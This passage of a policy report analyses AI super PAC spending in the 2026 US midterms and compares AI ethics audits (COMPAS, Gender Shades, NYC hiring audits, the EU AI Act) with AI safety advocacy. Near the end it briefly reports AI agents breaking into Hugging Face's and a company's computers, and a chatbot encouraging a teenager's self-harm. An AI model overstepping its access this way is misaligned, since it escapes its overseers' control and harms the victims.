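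Some of that other money was anonymous. Early in the campaign, Public First Action passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs from donors it would not name. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* pointed out that the group lists accountability and transparency as its top policy issue. Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000 under his own name, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is, but it means voters can't tell whether AI company shareholders paid for an advertisement.

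### Why the win rates don't compare

Bloomberg published the fullest count of the results, which NDTV Profit carried. Public First supplied its own spending figure. Two of the races with a Leading the Future candidate were still undecided.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

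Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker that found AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate seats, less than the roughly $117 million that Bloomberg reported for the two networks. Bloomberg's total may include state races and advertising by the nonprofits. Even that total was only about a quarter of the $445 million that Elon Musk alone spent on the elections.

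Leading the Future's higher win rate mostly reflects its choice of candidates, many of whom held safe seats. A network that backed 40 candidates who were certain to win and eight with even chances should expect 44 winners out of 48, or 92%, even if its advertisements changed nobody's vote. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found this pattern in the results of Fairshake, whose candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

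Most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The network and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

Public First's record isn't a clear measure of its money's effect either. Several Republicans it backed lost, and some of the winners it backed were sitting members of Congress. Both networks stayed out of most close general elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

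Spending on a candidate who is likely to win anyway can still buy goodwill, but the candidate doesn't have to support the group's policies in return. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules.

### Bores loses in New York

Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, was the only candidate Leading the Future had openly opposed by the time he lost. The group spent more than $8 million against him in the Democratic primary for a safe Manhattan seat. Its advertisements attacked his past job at the data company Palantir, among other things. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* counted more than $19 million from super PACs supporting him, over $13 million of it from Public First's Democratic arm. On 23 June he lost to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39%.

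Outside money on each side was roughly equal, because the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put at least $10 million behind Lasher. If his money is left out, the safety side appears to have spent more than twice as much as its opponents and still lost. Lasher also had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and of Governor Kathy Hochul, and had been the favourite from the start.

Leading the Future's attack on Bores may have helped him. Bettors on the prediction market Kalshi gave him a 10% chance of winning when the group entered the race in November 2025, and 31% on the day before the vote. The attack made him nationally known and brought in donors. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) called it a nice boost for a candidate who wasn't close to being the front-runner. An independent poll in April put Bores nine points behind,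 and by May the gap was four points or less. Much of the safety money arrived late, so it might explain some of that improvement, but so might months of sympathetic press coverage.

His defeat probably made little difference to how the district's representative will vote on AI. Lasher had promised to support a national moratorium on building data centres, and he said in his victory speech that he would not be guided by either of the "two big AI companies" that had shown such interest in the seat.

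The contest had more effect on the donors. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days around the primary, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). OpenAI employees protested, and the Brockmans withdrew a promised second gift to Leading the Future. The gift was $25 million, about three times what the network had spent against Bores. Greg Brockman said the group had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again.

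### Wiener and Rutinel win

Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, ran for the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. Public First transferred $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. In November he faced another Democrat, city supervisor Connie Chan, whom Pelosi and labour groups supported. Wiener led 55% to 44% with 57% of the vote counted, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*, though Chan expected the gap to narrow.

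Public First's $3 million may have helped Wiener win, since he beat another Democrat and a national swing to the Democrats can't explain that. But he was already well known for his work on housing and transgender rights. Israel also became a central topic of the campaign, according to The Times of Israel's *Scott Wiener claims Pelosi’s San Francisco seat in US midterms*. His lead was about 11 points, so he would probably have won without the money.

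Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, won the state's 8th district with help from Public First. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that he had made his work on AI central to his campaign. But a Republican had won the district by less than a percentage point in 2024, and in a year when Democrats won Senate seats in Ohio and South Carolina, almost any competent Democrat could have won it.

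Public First's money is more likely to have mattered in North Carolina, where Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly won her primary in March after the network spent more than $1.6 million supporting her. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. But her challenger, Nida Allam, was a progressive, and progressive Democrats have been among the AI industry's harshest critics. Foushee's win may therefore have affected who leads on AI more than how many members want to regulate it.

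### What voters were angry about

In NBC's exit poll in November, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Leading the Future's opponents took the election results as proof that defending the industry loses elections, and Carson called them "a crushing blow" to its campaign against regulation.

The exit polls also point to stronger reasons for the Democrats' victory. CBS News (2026) put Trump's approval at 38% in early results and found that voters most often chose the economy as their top issue, followed by the state of democracy. In the AP's survey of about 80,000 voters, roughly four in ten said they voted to express opposition to Trump (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

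Data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most Republicans also didn't want one in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Even so, a small shift between parties could have decided a close race.

Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes, however, that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some only added approval or zoning requirements. People who object to a data centre usually worry about the environment and local resources, concerns that have little to do with a model escaping human control.

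In an October poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33% a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The last figure is high for so extreme a prediction, and years of warnings from the safety organisations may have contributed to it. But extinction, their central concern, ranked well below job losses and hacking, which had been in the news all summer.

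Public support for regulation also came before the safety money. In September 2025, before Public First existed, Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development (Gold 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

The money may have done more to reassure politicians than to persuade voters. Leading the Future had meant to make an example of Bores, as Fairshake had done with its opponents in 2024. Instead, other candidates saw that someone the industry attacked could receive $19 million in outside help and come within four points of a strong favourite. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters' views on AI much more than the industry's money. If he is right, they could have supported regulation fairly safely even without Public First.

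Leading the Future can still have considerable influence through its existing allies. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. This means 41 senators are enough to block a bill. The network had just over $20 million left and said it would keep spending in the 2028 campaign.

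## Work on present-day AI harms: its aims, methods and laws compared

While donors funded the first research on strong AI, other researchers studied the harm that software was already doing to defendants, job applicants and people police wanted to identify. Their field, often called AI ethics, began to organise in the same years as AI safety. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, dates a group on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning to December 2014, a month before FLI's first open letter. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League followed in November 2016, and the AI Now Institute in New York a year later. These researchers had an advantage over MIRI and FHI because the systems they worried about already existed and could be tested.

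### COMPAS and the meaning of a fair score

The best-known early test came from the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, which in May 2016 examined COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the program's maker, Northpointe, based its scores on 137 questions about each defendant and kept the exact calculations secret.

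ProPublica's reporters could not inspect the COMPAS formula, so they checked its predictions. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they obtained two years of scores from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, kept only those given before trial, and matched them with later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated scores above 4, on a scale of 1 to 10, as "higher risk".

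| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People with no new arrest whom COMPAS had rated higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| People with a new arrest whom COMPAS had rated low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| People rated higher risk who did have a new arrest | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe relied on the third row. A higher-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for either group, so a judge could read it the same way regardless of the defendant's race.

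Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why both could be right about the numbers. Let *p* be the share of a group that police arrest again, *v* the share of higher-risk ratings that prove right, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the program misses. The share of harmless people who get a false alarm is then:

false alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

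Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and police later arrest 50 people in group A and 40 in group B. A program flags 60% of the people who are later arrested in each group, and 60% of its warnings are right in both. In group A it flags 30 people correctly and 20 wrongly, so 20 of the 50 people who were not arrested, or 40%, get a false alarm. In group B it flags 24 correctly and 16 wrongly, so 16 of the 60 people who were not arrested, or 27%, get a false alarm. The program treats the groups equally by Northpointe's standard, which compares how often warnings are right, but unequally by ProPublica's, which compares false alarm rates.

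In the Broward County data, the arrest rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. When the rates differ, no program can meet both standards unless it predicts perfectly, so the choice between them is a moral one. A harmless defendant cares about the chance of a false alarm, which may keep him in jail. But to equalise false alarms, a court might have to apply different cut-offs to the two groups, so that the same score freed one defendant and detained another. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against measuring fairness by equal false alarm rates.

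*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that a processing mistake in ProPublica's data had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely affected the false alarm rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held. A more serious problem is that arrests are an imperfect record of crime. If police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, the same behaviour leads to more arrests there, and a program that predicts arrests accurately will reproduce the difference.

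Two months after the investigation appeared, Wisconsin's Supreme Court cited it in a ruling that let judges keep using COMPAS but required a written warning about the scores' limits. In New York, the city councillor James Vacca drew on the investigation for a 2017 bill that would have made the city publish the code behind its automated decisions. The council amended the bill so that it only created a task force, whose members later complained that the city would not tell them which systems it used.

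### Gender Shades and a second audit

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. Light-skinned faces made up 80% of one existing test collection and 86% of another, so they assembled official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a standard six-point scale.

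| Share of faces misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

IBM's program misclassified about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women but only about one of the 385 lighter-skinned men. A buyer who saw only the bottom row of the table might have missed this and thought the programs good enough for everybody. The photographs from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent. There, Microsoft's program misclassified only darker-skinned women.

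The study tested how well programs guess a person's sex, which is a different task from identifying a suspect. The US standards agency NIST tested identification in 2019 and found that many programs falsely matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, although the best programs showed much smaller differences.

When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit in August 2018, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5%, Face++'s to 4% and IBM's to 17%. They also tested Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, neither of which was in the first audit, and found error rates of 31% and 23%. These two companies served as a rough control group, which evaluators of policy campaigns seldom have. The whole industry was improving, but the companies that Buolamwini and Gebru had publicly named were mostly far ahead of the two they had not, so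 the publicity probably changed the companies' conduct.

### AI Now and the police bans

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded AI Now to study what AI does to workers, public services and civil rights. In October 2016, the month of the White House report on AI, Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo had warned in *Nature* that fears about future machines were drawing attention away from systems already in use. In 2018, AI Now proposed "algorithmic impact assessments", which would require public agencies to describe a system and its likely effects before using it. A year later, Canada's government introduced a requirement with the same name for its own departments.

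Like FHI's staff, some of these researchers moved into government. In 2021 Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, hired Whittaker and two colleagues from AI Now as advisers. In December 2023 the commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, because the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. But Reuters had already exposed Rite Aid's cameras in 2020, so the commission would probably have had a case without the advisers.

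In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police from using face recognition. Oakland followed that summer and Boston in June 2020, and Portland, Oregon, went further by restricting private businesses too. The American Civil Liberties Union led much of the campaign. Supporters could cite the research on error rates, a problem that a more accurate product would address, or they could argue that the police should not be able to track everyone even with a perfect program.

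In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition business, Amazon suspended sales to police, and Microsoft promised not to sell to them until Congress passed a law. They acted within days of one another during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. The protests best explain the timing, since the research had been available for two years. The research helps to explain why the companies chose this product.

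Some of the bans have proved weak. New Orleans relaxed its ban in 2022 after a rise in violent crime, and *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. Detroit never banned the technology, but in 2024 it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its officers had arrested after a false match. Its police can no longer arrest someone based on a face recognition result alone.

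### New York's hiring audits

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law requires employers that use an automated hiring tool to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool.

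The auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the most successful group. If the tool passes 50% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.6. American regulators have long treated anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 only requires employers to publish the ratio, and they may still use a tool with a low one.

Few employers seem to have done so. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it gives them wide discretion to decide whether their tools are covered. A firm may not need an audit if it says a recruiter makes the real decision, and nobody outside the firm can check. *New Research*, by Consumer Reports, a partner in the study, concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find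 or use the notices and audits.

The penalties give employers little reason to publish their ratios. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) puts them at $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, whereas publishing a bad ratio could invite a discrimination lawsuit. The city also did little checking. New York State's comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that city staff had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's team found at least 17 possible violations in the same group. The city has promised to improve. Local Law 144 is binding, but so far it has changed few employers' conduct.

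### From the Blueprint to the AI Act

Biden's White House tried to set national principles in its October 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, privacy, an explanation of automated decisions, and a human being to turn to. The Blueprint was not binding, but in March 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test AI that affected people's rights or stop using it. The Trump administration replaced those instructions in 2025 but kept some of the testing requirements, whereas it ended the reporting duty for frontier models.

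European campaigners got more of what they wanted into law. In November 2021 the network European Digital Rights and more than 100 other groups asked for stricter prohibitions in the planned AI Act. Since February 2025 the Act has banned several uses of AI, including social scoring, software that reads employees' or pupils' emotions, and the mass collection of face images from the internet. The Commission's 2021 draft did not ban reading emotions at work or school, and legislators added that ban later. Campaigners had asked for it, but so had the EU's own data protection authorities. The campaigners did not get a complete ban on live face recognition in public places. The European Parliament voted for one in June 2023, but national governments insisted on exceptions for the police.

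The Act's rules for high-risk uses matter to more people. A company that sells hiring software, for example, will have to check its training data for bias, keep records and let a person overrule the results. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover. Businesses had lobbied for a delay, and the technical standards that companies needed were late. The amendment also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026.

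### The two efforts side by side

In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) write that AI safety grew out of a fear of extinction, while research on fair machine learning grew out of a concern with inequity. Researchers in the two fields also chose different kinds of evidence, donors and allies.

| | Catastrophic risk | Present-day harms |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Theory, forecasts, and since about 2023 tests of frontier models | Audits of products in use, court and police records, victims' accounts |
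| Funders | Open Philanthropy, technology fortunes, AI companies | General foundations such as Ford and MacArthur, universities |
| Allies | Security officials, some laboratories, and lately unions and child-safety groups | Civil rights groups, unions, consumer and privacy groups |
| Preferred instruments | Safety frameworks, model testing, compute thresholds, limits on development | Bans on particular uses, bias audits, explanations, the right to sue |
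| Furthest influence | Binding duties on a few developers; companies publish safety frameworks | Binding duties on some users and sellers; audited companies improved their products |

Each field's method affects what it overlooks. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, say that safety researchers want a machine to learn what people value by observing them, as CHAI's household robot does. That avoids an argument about values, but it leaves open whose values count when people disagree. Fairness researchers translate standards that institutions already use into rules for software. Their critics complain that the mathematics can leave out the social setting. In the COMPAS dispute, for example, researchers argued for years over which error rates to equalise, though a court could also have asked whether it should be using the scores at all.

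Companies have some influence over both fields. Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft when she co-wrote *Gender Shades*. She then led an ethics team at Google until December 2020, when she lost her job in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google said she had resigned, but she said it had fired her.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts

Gebru and her co-authors on that paper were among the first to criticise FLI's pause letter in March 2023, which had cited their work. They argued that the letter was about imaginary future minds and left out what companies were doing to people now. By that summer many others were making the same complaint. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in *Nature* that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks.

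Critics argue that because stories about extinction are more dramatic than stories about rejected job applications, they take a larger share of the limited time and money that legislators, journalists and donors have, leaving less help for people whom software is already hurting. Some add that this suits AI companies, which would rather discuss rules for machines they haven't built than rules for products they are selling.

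Defenders of safety work reply that the same laws can often serve both agendas. An agency that receives incident reports can learn about a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to harm himself as well as an AI agent that broke into a company's computers. Audits, protection for whistleblowers and access for outside researchers can also serve both. New York's experience with hiring audits is useful to states that want frontier developers audited, since it shows what can happen when companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them and nobody checks.

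But a shared policy tool helps both sides only if legislators define it broadly. California's SB 53 requires incident reports, yet its definitions exclude wrongful arrests and biased hiring tools. Wang points out that a model could meet the requirements of California's earlier bill, SB 1047, and still fail the Blueprint's test of safety, or pass the Blueprint's test and fail SB 1047. An auditor may also be qualified to assess only one kind of harm, since someone who can calculate impact ratios may know nothing about pathogens.

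Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about AI's existential risks distract the public from its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and published their hypotheses in advance. Participants read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in one newspaper's style, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

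The items about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also thought AI slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. The second experiment provides the best evidence that these items distract from immediate harms, because people who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. People in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

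This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which hearing about extinction makes people stop caring about bias. But the participants answered right after reading a few headlines, which is very different from following years of news coverage. They could also rate every risk highly, whereas institutions have to choose. A committee chair with one free afternoon must pick between a hearing on pathogens and one on hiring software, and a foundation can't give the same money to two projects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

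The record among legislators is mixed. Britain fits the argument best. In September 2023, as its new taskforce on frontier AI was naming its advisers, the government did not renew the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had worked mainly on data and algorithmic bias. Most of the discussion of risks at the Bletchley summit then concerned catastrophic ones. Parliament was more sceptical. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a House of Lords finding that fears of threats to human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

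In the United States, Biden's 2023 order covered discrimination, workers' rights and privacy as well as frontier models. Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, but in May 2025 it criminalised publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including faked ones, and required websites to remove them within 48 hours. Kamala Harris had described this harm during the Bletchley summit. Europe postponed its high-risk rules because of business pressure and late standards, while the AI Office could begin enforcing its rules on general-purpose models on schedule that August. The people who wanted the delay were not asking for more attention to extinction, so it is weak evidence that concern about extinction distracted from present-day harms.

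Donors have also continued to fund work on present-day harms. In August 2023, months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than all its earlier grants to the group combined. That November, ten foundations promised over $200 million for work on AI's effects on rights, workers and democracy, and in October 2025 a similar coalition announced $500 million. These grants are small beside what Open Philanthropy and the laboratories spend, but they grew while extinction was in the news. Nobody has data that could settle whether they would have grown faster without the extinction debate, or whether there would have been less public interest in AI and less money for anything connected with it.

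### Attempts to join the camps

Some researchers thought early on that the division was a mistake. In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, proposed that people worried about near-term AI and those worried about long-term AI should unite against researchers who build AI for its intellectual interest and give little thought to its effects. He advised campaigners to emphasise present systems because policymakers cared more about them, and he expected the resulting habits and rules to help with later systems.

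Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge made a related argument in 2019, that how governments and companies handle today's problems will shape the institutions that have to handle more powerful AI, and that research on making systems reliable and understandable helps with both. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adds that present-day harms may make a catastrophe more likely. For example, if AI-generated falsehoods weaken trust in government, a country may respond worse to a pandemic. This gives someone who cares only about extinction a reason to work on misinformation, though perhaps not on wrongful arrests.

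Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in 2020 that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports their argument, because a loss of control that safety researchers had predicted became a present-day harm with an identifiable victim.

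Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, tried to show that AI safety already includes both kinds of work. They reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with ordinary faults such as noisy data. They conclude that the field should welcome people who don't accept the arguments about extinction. But their search terms made this result likely, because "robust" appears in many routine engineering papers. They also acknowledge leaving out the forums where many people who worry about extinction publish.

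The risks that most worry experts don't belong clearly to one camp either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of risk concerned them most over the years to 2030. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%.

The camps still disagreed over theory in 2025. In June, AI Now argued that companies use the promise of AGI to deflect questions about what their products do now. A few months earlier, Britain's institute had announced that it would not work on bias. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology and doubt the extinction arguments. But in November they joined Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect superintelligence soon in publishing a list of shared views. They agreed that alignment remains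 unsolved and that governments should require more transparency, auditing and reporting.

In Congress, the attempts to override state AI laws in 2025 and 2026 did more than any paper to bring the camps together. Safety groups, unions, child-safety organisations and consumer advocates all campaigned against them, each to protect different laws. The alliance has held partly because no one has yet offered either side a good enough deal to leave it. A federal bill that combined strict rules for frontier developers with an end to state laws on biased or harmful products would force the safety groups to choose between those rules and the alliance.
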